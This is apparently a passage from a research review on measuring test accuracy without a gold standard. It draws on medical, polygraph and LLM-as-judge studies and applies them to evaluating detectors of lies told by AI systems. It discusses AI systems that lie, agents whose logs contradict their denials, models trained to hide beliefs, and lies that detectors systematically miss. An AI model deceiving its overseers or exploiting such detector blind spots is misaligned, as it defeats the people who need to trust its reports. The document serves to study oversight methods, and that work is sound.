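| | Labeled toxic | Sensitivity | Specificity | Range for the share of toxic responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56.2% | 79.5% | 87.1% | 49.7–70.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.3% | 66.2% | 84.9% | 39.1–73.0% |
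| Claude 2 | 27.2% | 34.5% | 86.3% | 15.6–78.9% |

All three ranges contain GPT-4's range, so the weaker models do not narrow it. Using the full pattern of which models agreed on which responses did not narrow it either. To allow for sampling error, Chen and colleagues replaced the measured error rates with cautious lower limits, which widened the range to 46.8–74.4%.

Keeping track of which model gave which label narrowed the range considerably. If investigators know only how many of the three models called each response toxic, and the models' average accuracy, the range is 34.8–73.1%, almost twice as wide as GPT-4's. For a further 28,194 responses, the stored data contained only these vote counts, and the range was 55.4–100%.

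These ranges had to contain the experts' 65%, because the error rates came from the same 1,000 responses. The application therefore shows how wide the ranges are, but not whether they remain correct when the error rates come from elsewhere.

The same data show how much assuming independence would have distorted the estimates. The three models all missed the same 14.2% of toxic responses and all flagged the same 4.3% of harmless ones. If their errors had been independent, those figures would have been 4.5% and 0.3%. Applied to the published patterns, the three-test formulas, which assume independence, estimate the share of toxic responses at 51% and GPT-4's sensitivity at 97%. The experts' figures were 65% and 79.5%.

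When one model answers the same question several times, the spread of its answers can also narrow the range of possible prevalences. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, a model answered five times about each item, and the investigators knew that its answers were right at least 70% of the time on average for both positive and negative items. The average number of positive answers alone put the prevalence between 38% and 81%. The share of items with zero, one, two or more positive answers narrowed this to between 48% and 78%. The true prevalence was 65%.

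### A COVID-19 test against an imperfect reference

The same kind of reasoning can put bounds on a new test's accuracy. The usual formulas for correcting a reference's errors assume conditional independence. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, drops that assumption and derives the narrowest bounds that the data allow when investigators know the reference's error rates.

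One application is BinaxNOW, a rapid antigen test for COVID-19. The study that supported its emergency authorization in the United States compared it with PCR in 460 people who had recently developed symptoms:

| | PCR positive | PCR negative |
|---|---|---|
| BinaxNOW positive | 99 | 5 |
| BinaxNOW negative | 18 | 338 |

The apparent sensitivity is 99/117, or 84.6%. Obradović assumes that PCR detects 90% of infections and never gives a false positive. The 117 people with positive PCR results are then 90% of the infected, so 130 people were infected and PCR missed 13 of them.

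Those 13 are among the 343 people who tested negative on PCR. BinaxNOW was positive for five people in that group, so it detected between zero and five of the 13. Its true sensitivity is between 76.2% (99/130) and 80% (104/130). Its specificity is between 98.5%, if none of the five were infected, and 100%, if all of them were.

The apparent sensitivity is above this range, so the two tests seem to miss the same people. If their errors were independent, BinaxNOW should have detected about 11 of the 13 infections that PCR missed, more than twice the number of positive results available.

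Obradović repeated the calculation with data from an independent study:

| | Apparent sensitivity | Range for true sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms, authorization study | 84.6% | 76.2–80.0% |
| Symptoms, independent study | 81.9% | 73.7–74.4% |
| No symptoms, independent study | 68.8% | 61.9–71.2% |

The FDA required an estimated sensitivity of at least 80% for emergency authorization. BinaxNOW met this requirement when judged against PCR, but its true sensitivity may have been below 80%. Accounting for sampling error would widen these ranges.

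A further assumption can narrow a range without requiring independence. Both tests use swabs, so a poor sample could cause both to miss an infection. Obradović considers it plausible that when PCR misses an infection, BinaxNOW is at least as likely to miss it as to detect it. This assumption lowers the top of the range for people without symptoms from 71.2% to 66.9%. It has no effect on the other two ranges, because BinaxNOW already detected fewer than half of the infections that PCR missed.

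The results depend on the estimate that PCR has 90% sensitivity, which comes from studies with debatable assumptions. One study retested negative samples from people who later tested positive, and assumed the retests were error-free. If PCR's sensitivity were 80%, the range for the authorization study would be 67.7–71.1%, which does not overlap with the original range.

The ranges are narrow here partly because PCR has no false positives and the two tests seldom disagree in BinaxNOW's favour. Obradović gives an example with wider ranges. Half of the people are ill, the reference has 90% sensitivity and specificity, and the new test agrees with it 90% of the time. If the tests disagree only where the reference is wrong, the new test is perfect. If they disagree only where the reference is right, the new test makes all of the reference's errors as well as its own, and its sensitivity and specificity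 are 80%. The data are the same in both cases, so they can't show which test is better.

The same limits apply to any yes-or-no classifier scored against imperfect labels. If a lie detector agreed with 90% of the labels on a balanced set of statements, its balanced accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 100%. Calculating this range requires knowing the labels' error rates.

### Letting experts' judgments choose

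Instead of reporting every possible value, investigators can use a prior to say which values are more plausible. Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal (1995), in *Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests*, did this for *Strongyloides*, a parasitic worm. They had results from 162 Cambodian refugees who arrived in Montreal in 1982 and 1983:

| | Stool examination positive | Stool examination negative |
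|---|---|---|
| Blood test positive | 38 | 87 |
| Blood test negative | 2 | 35 |

The stool examination was positive for 25% of the refugees and the blood test for 77%. As with any two tests in one population, the data alone cannot determine the error rates. *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests* (Dendukuri and Joseph, 2001) points out that these results are consistent with a perfect stool examination and a prevalence of 25%, with a perfect blood test and a prevalence of 77%, and even with a prevalence of 100%.

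These possibilities are not equally plausible. A technician who sees the worm under a microscope is unlikely to be mistaken, but can easily miss an infection. The blood test can stay positive after a cure. Joseph and colleagues asked specialists in tropical disease for a plausible range for each error rate, and combined these with the data:

| | Experts' range | Estimate from experts and data | 95% interval |
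|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of stool examination | 5–45% | 31% | 22–44% |
| Specificity of stool examination | 90–100% | 96% | 91–99% |
| Sensitivity of blood test | 65–95% | 89% | 80–95% |
| Specificity of blood test | 35–100% | 67% | 36–95% |
| Prevalence | 0–100% | 76% | 52–91% |

The data added almost nothing to what the experts believed about the blood test's specificity, because only about 39 refugees were uninfected and nobody knew which ones. For the stool examination's specificity, the experts' opinion carried as much weight as test results from 75 uninfected people, so it outweighed the data.

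Normally a prior matters less as the data accumulate. Gustafson (2002), in *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability, and Prior Information*, explains why this fails when a model is not identified. He separates what the data can determine, I, from what they cannot, N. For two tests in one population, I is the probability of each pattern of results, and N could be the prevalence and one test's sensitivity. Since the probability of the data depends only on I:

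P(N | I, data) = P(N | I)

A study with unlimited data would determine I exactly, but N would remain as uncertain as the prior implied for that value of I.

Suppose a detector flags 30% of statements. This could be because 28.6% of them are lies and the detector has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, or because only 6.7% are lies and it has 100% sensitivity and 75% specificity. An investigator who considers the first explanation three times as probable as the second will still do so after the detector has classified a million statements, because both explanations predict the same 30%.

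Investigators can still learn something about N indirectly. If the detector had flagged 5% of statements, its specificity could not be 75% unless at least 80% of the statements were lies, because otherwise the false positives alone would exceed the number of flagged statements. A prior that assigns a low probability to such a high share of lies would also assign a low probability to a specificity of 75%.

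Gustafson found that a rough prior can work better than making the model identified. He simulated two tests on 2,000 people in two settings. One approach used a single population and a prior that treated every sensitivity and specificity as probably close to a particular value. The other was Hui and Walter's, with two populations whose prevalence differed by seven percentage points and no prior knowledge of accuracy. The table shows the typical error in the estimated prevalence:

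| | True prevalence 30% | True prevalence 15% |
|---|---|---|
| One population, prior centred on 82% accuracy | 1.9 points | 7.6 points |
| One population, prior centred on 91% accuracy | 3.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Two populations, no prior knowledge | 6.4 points | 13.3 points |

The two-population method did worst because the populations were too similar. But using a reasonable prior could also give misleading results. In the second setting, one test had a specificity of 65%, far from the values expected under either prior. With the prior centred on 82%, intervals that should have contained the true prevalence 80% of the time contained it only 4% of the time.

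All of these models, including Joseph and colleagues', assume that the tests err independently. Dendukuri and Joseph extended the method to dependent tests by giving the covariances priors too. In another simulation, Gustafson used a prior that treated a correlation of 0.25 between the tests' errors as a quarter as plausible as no correlation. The table shows how often the 80% intervals contained the true prevalence:

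| True correlation | Model assuming independence | Model allowing dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 93% |
| 0.125 | 4% | 74% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 23% |

The intervals that allowed for dependence were about three times as wide as those that assumed independence. They were far more reliable at a correlation of 0.125, but at 0.25 most of them still missed the true value, because the prior gave such a correlation a low probability. Dendukuri and Joseph warn that the prior influences the result even with an infinite sample. An investigator who uses a prior therefore has to show how the answer changes under other reasonable priors.

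### What disagreements prove

Some conclusions need no outside knowledge. If two judges give different answers to the same question, they cannot both be right. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, uses this fact to build an alarm. A user states how accurate the judges must be, and a program checks every possible answer key. If there is no key under which all the judges meet the standard, at least one judge fails it.

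The example comes from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges compare two AI replies and pick the better one or declare a tie. GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's creators judged the same 25 comparisons. The paper labels the two judges inconsistently, but the item-by-item list in a follow-up, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025), shows that the panel, rather than GPT-4, often declared a tie.

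| Creators' answer | GPT-4's answer | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3 |
| A | B | 2 |
| B | B | 10 |
| Tie | A | 1 |
| Tie | B | 6 |
| Tie | Tie | 3 |

The judges agree on 16 of the 25 comparisons and disagree on nine. Both can be right when they agree, but only one can be right when they disagree, so together they have at most 2 × 16 + 9 = 41 right answers. If each had 21 or more, the total would be at least 42. At least one judge is therefore right on 20 or fewer comparisons, an accuracy of at most 80%. This holds whatever the correct answers are and however the judges' errors are related.

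Corrada-Emmanuel sets a stricter kind of standard, which each judge has to meet separately for the comparisons where A is better, where B is better and where the replies are tied. The first paper concludes that the judges cannot both be at least 50% accurate on all three, and the follow-up lowers the figure to about 46%. The counts do not support either conclusion. Suppose that A is better in six comparisons, B is better in 15 and four are ties. The judges could then have scored as follows:

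| Correct answer | Comparisons | Creators right | GPT-4 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Tie | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Both would be right on at least two-thirds of each kind, so an alarm set at 50% should stay silent. An alarm set at 70% should sound, for these reasons:

- GPT-4 answered A only four times. To be right on 70% of the comparisons where A is better, there can be at most five of them.
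- The creators answered B ten times, so B can be better in at most 14.
- GPT-4 declared only three ties, so there can be at most four.

That makes 23 comparisons at most, but there were 25, so no answer key allows both judges to meet the standard. The same argument rules out both judges meeting any standard above two-thirds.

Corrada-Emmanuel also had the majority view of other human experts on these comparisons. By that standard, the creators were right on 14 comparisons and GPT-4 on 15, so the limit of 80% was correct but far above either judge's accuracy. The two judges must also have agreed on at least two wrong answers, since they would otherwise have had more right answers in total.

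An alarm does not show which judge is at fault, and the judges may not be at fault. Human experts agreed on only about 80% of MT-Bench comparisons, so some questions may have no correct answer. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests treating a proposed answer key as one more judge. If the alarm sounds only after the key is added, either the key or one of the judges must be wrong.

A team could use this method to check claims about lie detectors. Suppose the developers of two detectors each claim 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity. If both claims are true, the detectors disagree on at most 10% of lies and 2% of honest statements, so they disagree on at most 10% of any collection of statements. If they disagree on 15% of a collection, at least one claim is false for that collection. If the team also knows that at least 90% of the statements are honest, disagreement on more than 2.8% is enough to show that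 at least one claim is false.

However, detectors raise no alarm when they agree on a wrong answer, as they might if they all follow human belief. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) states that the logic can never prove that all the classifiers are working correctly. Adding more detectors helps only if one of them disagrees with the rest. A detector that makes very different errors is therefore more useful here than several similar ones, even if it is less accurate.

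### Which inputs a truth detector evaluation could supply

The methods differ most in what investigators have to know beforehand:

| Method | What it assumes | What it yields | Could a truth detector evaluation supply the inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range for prevalence | A minimum sensitivity and specificity | Lower and upper limits on the share of lies | Partly: a minimum specificity is easier to establish than a minimum sensitivity |
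| Range for accuracy | The reference's error rates, or limits on them | Limits on the detector's sensitivity and specificity | Only if someone has checked the labels against something better |
| Priors | Experts' judgments about the unknowns | A probability for each possible value | Yes, but experts have little experience with lies that nobody instructed a model to tell |
| Consistency checks | That each question has a correct answer | Proof that some detectors fall short of a stated accuracy | Yes: they need only the detectors' verdicts |

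Priors are harder to justify for lie detectors than for stool examinations. The specialists in Montreal could draw on published studies and clinical experience with the same tests, but a probe's accuracy on one AI model may be a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

The range for prevalence is more promising, because its lower limit does not depend on sensitivity. Suppose a detector flags 5% of an AI system's statements, and a team knows the detector wrongly flags at most 2% of honest ones. Then at least (0.05 − 0.02) / 0.98, or 3.1%, of the statements are lies. The 2% limit has to hold for the honest statements this system actually makes, including any fiction it writes.

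The upper limit requires a minimum sensitivity that covers every kind of lie the system tells, including lies that people believe. If a detector that follows human belief catches only 5% of those, and the team cannot rule out that the system tells only such lies, the upper limit is 0.05 / 0.05, or 100%. The team could then prove that the system sometimes lies, but could not prove that it rarely does.

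## How much does a small set of verified cases help?

For many diseases, a definitive test exists but is too invasive or expensive to give to everyone. Koukounari and colleagues expect a urine test for parasite DNA to become accepted as a gold standard for schistosomiasis, but many of the countries that need it lack the money, trained staff and laboratory supplies. Investigators can still give the definitive test to some subjects. Even a few verified cases can settle questions that unlimited unverified data cannot, but their value depends a lot on how investigators choose whom to verify.

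### Verification bias

Doctors usually order a definitive test because an earlier test was positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives* gives the example of PSA, a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above a threshold, so little is known about how many men with lower PSA have cancer.

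Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are ill, and a test has 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Investigators verify everyone who tests positive and a random tenth of those who test negative:

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, verified | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Negative, verified | 3 | 81 | 84 |
| Negative, not verified | 27 | 729 | 756 |

The investigators know only the total in the last row. If they leave those people out, the test appears to have a sensitivity of 70/73, or 96%, and a specificity of 81/171, or 47%. This error, called verification bias, makes sensitivity look too high because most of the missed cases are among the unverified people, and specificity too low because most of the correct negatives are there too.

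In 1983, Begg and Greenes proposed a correction that uses the verified people to estimate how many of the unverified are ill, separately for positive and negative results. Here 3 of the 84 verified negatives are ill, so about 30 of all 840 negatives should be. The corrected sensitivity is 70 / (70 + 30), or 70%, and the corrected specificity is 810 / (810 + 90), or 90%, which are the true values.

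The correction can make a large difference. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* applied it to a test for breast cancer that examines cells drawn through a needle. The estimated sensitivity fell from 97% to 86%, while the specificity hardly changed.

According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, the method assumes that the decision to verify depends only on the index test's result, so the verified people are a random sample of those with the same result. Doctors often violate this assumption by ordering a biopsy for a patient who tests negative but has worrying symptoms. If this raised the number of ill people among the 84 verified negatives from 3 to 9, the correction would put 90 ill people among all the negatives and estimate the sensitivity at 44%.

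Chance can cause similar errors when the verified negatives include few missed cases. In about one study in 25, a random tenth of the negatives would contain none of the 30 ill people who tested negative, so the corrected sensitivity would be 100%.

If investigators verify no negatives, they can't use the correction, but they can still compare two tests. Suppose they verify everyone who is positive on at least one test. The first test finds 70 ill people and the second finds 50, so the first test's sensitivity is 1.4 times the second's, however many ill people both tests missed. Estimating either sensitivity requires the number both tests missed. If the errors are independent and 35 of these ill people were positive on both tests, there are 70 × 50 / 35 = 100 ill people. If the tests tend to miss the same people, there are more than 100.

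### Choosing between models

Verified cases can also help when tests share errors. In the earlier example of four tests, Models A and B fitted the results equally well, although only Model A was correct.

The two models differ sharply on people who are negative on tests 1 and 2 but positive on tests 3 and 4. About 51 in 1,000 people have this pattern. Under Model A, 75% of them are ill, and under Model B only 2% are. If investigators verified ten of them, they would expect to find seven or eight ill under Model A and none under Model B. Verifying 100 people chosen at random would probably also distinguish the models, because about five would have this pattern.

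Verifying people who are positive on all four tests would barely help to tell the two models apart, because Model A predicts that 99.7% of them are ill and Model B predicts 98.6%. This matters for truth detectors because a team is most likely to investigate the statements that every detector flags.

Albert and Dodd (2008), in *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters*, studied this approach in general by extending two kinds of dependence model to use both verified and unverified subjects. They found that including verified subjects makes it easier to choose between models. They considered both random verification and verification that depends on the test results, and applied the method to a study of digital X-rays for stomach cancer. According to the US National Institutes of Health's research summary, *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*,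 verifying even a small percentage of subjects makes the estimated error rates insensitive to the assumed dependence.

Albert and Dodd's simulations gave all six tests the same sensitivity and specificity. Koukounari and colleagues repeated the simulations with tests that differed in accuracy and a range of prevalences. They concluded that partial verification is necessary when the disease is rare, because the models then fit poorly. But a random sample contains few cases of a rare disease. If 1% of people are ill, verifying 100 at random will find one ill person on average.

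### Labels that depend on the test

Verification only helps if the definitive answer doesn't depend on the result of the test being evaluated, called the index test. Incorporation bias arises when the index test's result is part of the reference standard. For example, if a rule counts a person as ill whenever the index test or another test is positive, the index test can't have any false positives, so its apparent specificity is 100% even if its results are random.

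Investigators sometimes have to choose between partial verification bias and incorporation bias. Doctors test for a protein called 14-3-3 to help diagnose Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease. *Partial verification bias and incorporation bias affected accuracy estimates of diagnostic studies* (2016) simulated studies of this test with different reference standards. An autopsy is definitive but available for only a small fraction of patients. Doctors can diagnose more patients during life, but the protein test is one of the criteria for that diagnosis.

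A related problem, differential verification, occurs when people with different test results get different reference standards. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* notes that the resulting bias can go in either direction. A team evaluating a truth detector would create this problem by investigating flagged statements thoroughly and reading the rest quickly.

Truth detector studies can have a similar bias. For example, in the June 2026 comparison of four lie detectors, the judge and the labels both relied on the models' written reasoning.

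### Confessions and the polygraph

The polygraph, the best-known lie detector for people, records sweating, breathing and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. In field studies, which use real criminal cases, researchers usually rely on confessions to establish who was lying. A confession identifies the guilty suspect and may also clear the other suspects in the case.

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (US National Research Council, 2003) reviewed the evidence on polygraph accuracy. The median AUC was 0.86 in laboratory studies, where volunteers commit mock crimes, and 0.89 in the few field studies of adequate quality. The council concluded that the polygraph can distinguish lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection", but that these studies almost certainly overstate its accuracy in real investigations.

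The psychologist William Iacono has long criticized the use of confessions to check polygraph accuracy, including in *Accuracy of polygraph techniques* (2008). Examiners interrogate suspects who fail the test, and many confessions come from those interrogations. A guilty suspect who passes is unlikely to face the same pressure, so the case stays unsolved and researchers leave it out. An innocent suspect who fails usually doesn't confess either, so researchers tend to leave out that error too.

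For example, suppose there are 1,000 crimes, each with one guilty and one innocent suspect, and that any suspect who takes the polygraph has a 50% chance of failing, whether guilty or innocent. For each crime, the examiner tests the suspects one at a time in random order and stops when one fails. A guilty suspect who fails confesses 40% of the time, and nobody else confesses.

- In 500 cases, the guilty suspect goes first. Half of them fail, and 100 confess.
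- In the other 500, the innocent suspect goes first. Half of them pass, half of the guilty suspects tested next then fail, and 50 of those confess.

Researchers who collect the cases with confessions will find 150 guilty suspects, who all failed, and 50 innocent ones, who all passed, so the coin toss will appear perfectly accurate.

Having other experts score the recordings without knowing the outcome does not remove the bias. The same recordings led to the interrogations, so if the experts score them as the original examiners did, they will reproduce the perfect record. Begg and Greenes's correction can't help either, because in this example researchers never verify a guilty suspect who passed.

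The laboratory results suggest that real polygraph tests are probably better than a coin toss. But the confession studies can't show how much better, because a useless test could have produced their results.

### Correcting an AI judge's score

Developers often use an AI judge to estimate how frequently another model fails, for example by giving wrong answers or unsafe advice. If w is the share of responses that the judge flags and p is the true share, then:

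w = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives the formula used earlier to correct AI agents' success rates. It is called the Rogan–Gladen correction, after the researchers who published it in 1978:

p = (w + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend using a small set of verified cases with AI judges. In their example, a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones overrates models whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates those above. A model with 60% accuracy would score 66% and one with 90% accuracy would score 84%, which shrinks the gap from 30 points to 18.

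The correction needs the judge's error rates, which usually come from a small set of responses that people have labeled. Lee and colleagues therefore derive a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both this set and the judge's verdicts. Running the judge on more responses reduces only the uncertainty from the verdicts.

When lies are rare, the corrected estimate of their share depends almost entirely on the specificity. Suppose a detector with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 5% of statements. The corrected share of lies is 0.03 / 0.78, or 3.8%. If the specificity is really 96%, the share is 1.3%, and if it is 95%, the share is zero. Lowering the sensitivity from 80% to 78% raises the share by only about a tenth of a percentage point. According to the formula for the interval, the team should verify about nine honest statements for every lie. This helps because verified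 lies are hard to find, but measuring the specificity to within one percentage point would still take about 750 honest statements.

Error rates measured on one model may not hold for another, as with the judges of AI agents. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the resulting bias can be severe when J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) is small. If J is 0.2, an error of two percentage points in the specificity can shift the result by up to ten points.

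Lee and colleagues say that their correction, unlike several alternatives, remains unbiased when the labeled set and the test set come from different distributions. This is true if the sets differ in their share of correct answers but the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both. A labeled set that is half lies can then be used for conversations in which lies are rare.

### How many labels can a judge save?

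Another approach, prediction-powered inference, does not need separate error rates. Suppose a detector flags 5% of 100,000 statements. Investigators verify a random sample of 1,000 from the full set and find 40 lies, while the detector flagged 52 statements in that sample. The detector's rate in the sample was 1.2 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for the full set is 3.8%.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how much such methods can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. Even with unlimited verdicts, no unbiased method can do better than multiplying the effective number of true labels by:

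1 / (1 − ρ²)

They then showed that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. In that case, the judge can at best halve the number of true labels needed. These conditions usually hold when an older model judges a newer and better one.

In their experiments with models from 2024, the savings were often much smaller. The factor stayed below two on a test of chatbot replies. On a test of general knowledge, it exceeded two only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. The factor rose when the judge gave a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict, and it then slightly exceeded two for a model about five points less accurate than the judge.

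For a lie detector, the limit of two applies whenever its errors outnumber the lies, provided that it is right at least half the time. The saving can be much smaller than that. For a detector with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the formula gives:

| Share of statements that are lies | Greatest multiplication of true labels |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 |
| 10% | 2.6 |
| 4% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 1.3 |
| 0.1% | 1.03 |

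High agreement with the truth is therefore weak evidence that a detector is useful. If 1% of statements are lies, a detector that never flags anything agrees with the truth 99% of the time but does not reduce the number of verified labels needed.

Dorner and colleagues note that the limit does not apply if judging is much easier than the task itself, and that it assumes investigators choose what to verify uniformly at random. In the row for 1%, the detector flags less than 3% of statements. If investigators used about a fifth of their labels on those statements and weighted the results to correct for the oversampling, they would need about a third as many labels as with uniform sampling and no detector.

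*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that accepts a small bias to make estimates more precise. The method uses the human labels and the judge's verdicts to estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together by maximum likelihood. It also restricts each error rate to a range calculated from the human labels. For example, if people have confirmed 20 failures and the judge caught 16 of them, the method restricts the judge's sensitivity to between about 67% and 87%.

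This reduced the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the estimates and the truth, by up to about 9% compared with the best alternatives. Using separate ranges for different levels of the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. These gains are roughly equivalent to having 10% and 43% more human labels, and they were largest when labels were scarce. But if a range excludes the true error rate, the estimate is biased, and collecting more verdicts from the judge will not correct the bias.

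### What could count as a verified lie?

All of these methods assume that somebody can find out the truth about a few cases. For a lie, that means finding out both that a statement is false and that the AI system believed it was false. Researchers have several possible sources, and each leaves out some kinds of lie:

| Source | Evidence of a lie | Lies it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed incidents | Logs or other records contradict what the system said about its actions | Those that nobody suspected or that left no record |
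| Confessions | The system admits the lie under questioning | Those it continues to deny |
| Written reasoning | The system writes that it intends to deceive | Those it tells without writing about them |
| Models trained to hide a belief | The belief affects what the model does on unfamiliar tasks | Those that arise in other ways |
| Staged situations | Researchers arranged the facts themselves | Those the system tells only when it does not suspect a test |
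| Random audits | Investigators thoroughly check statements chosen at random | Those that investigators cannot recognize |

Confirmed incidents are probably the most convincing cases individually, particularly when an agent's logs show that it did something it later denied. But like the men with high PSA, they were investigated because something looked wrong, so the sample is missing the lies that looked normal. If the detector raised the suspicion, its sensitivity on the confirmed cases will overstate its sensitivity on all lies.

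Confessions have the same weakness here as in polygraph studies, especially if a team questions the system only after a detector flags a statement. An AI system may also confess to a lie it did not tell, because models tend to agree with the user.

Models trained to hide a belief avoid this kind of selection, since researchers choose the belief before running any detector. They are mainly useful for showing that a detector fails, because a detector that catches their lies may not catch others. Developers cannot claim that a detector catches lies in general if it misses lies where researchers have verified both that the statement is false and what the model believes.

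Only random audits address verification bias directly, and they have to be large when lies are rare. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of 100,000 statements, and investigators confirm that 500 of these are lies. They then audit 300 of the other 99,000 statements and find no lies. At 95% confidence, up to 1% of the unflagged statements could still be lies. That would mean 990 missed lies and a sensitivity of only 34%. To show that the sensitivity is at least 80%, the investigators would have to audit about 2,400 unflagged statements without finding a lie.

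Even then, the result covers only lies that an audit can recognize. Suppose investigators can recognize half of 1,000 lies, and the detector catches 80% of that half and 5% of the rest. The investigators will measure a sensitivity of 80% no matter how many statements they audit, but the true figure is 42.5%. They will also count 25 lies that the detector caught as false positives, because they can't recognize them as lies.
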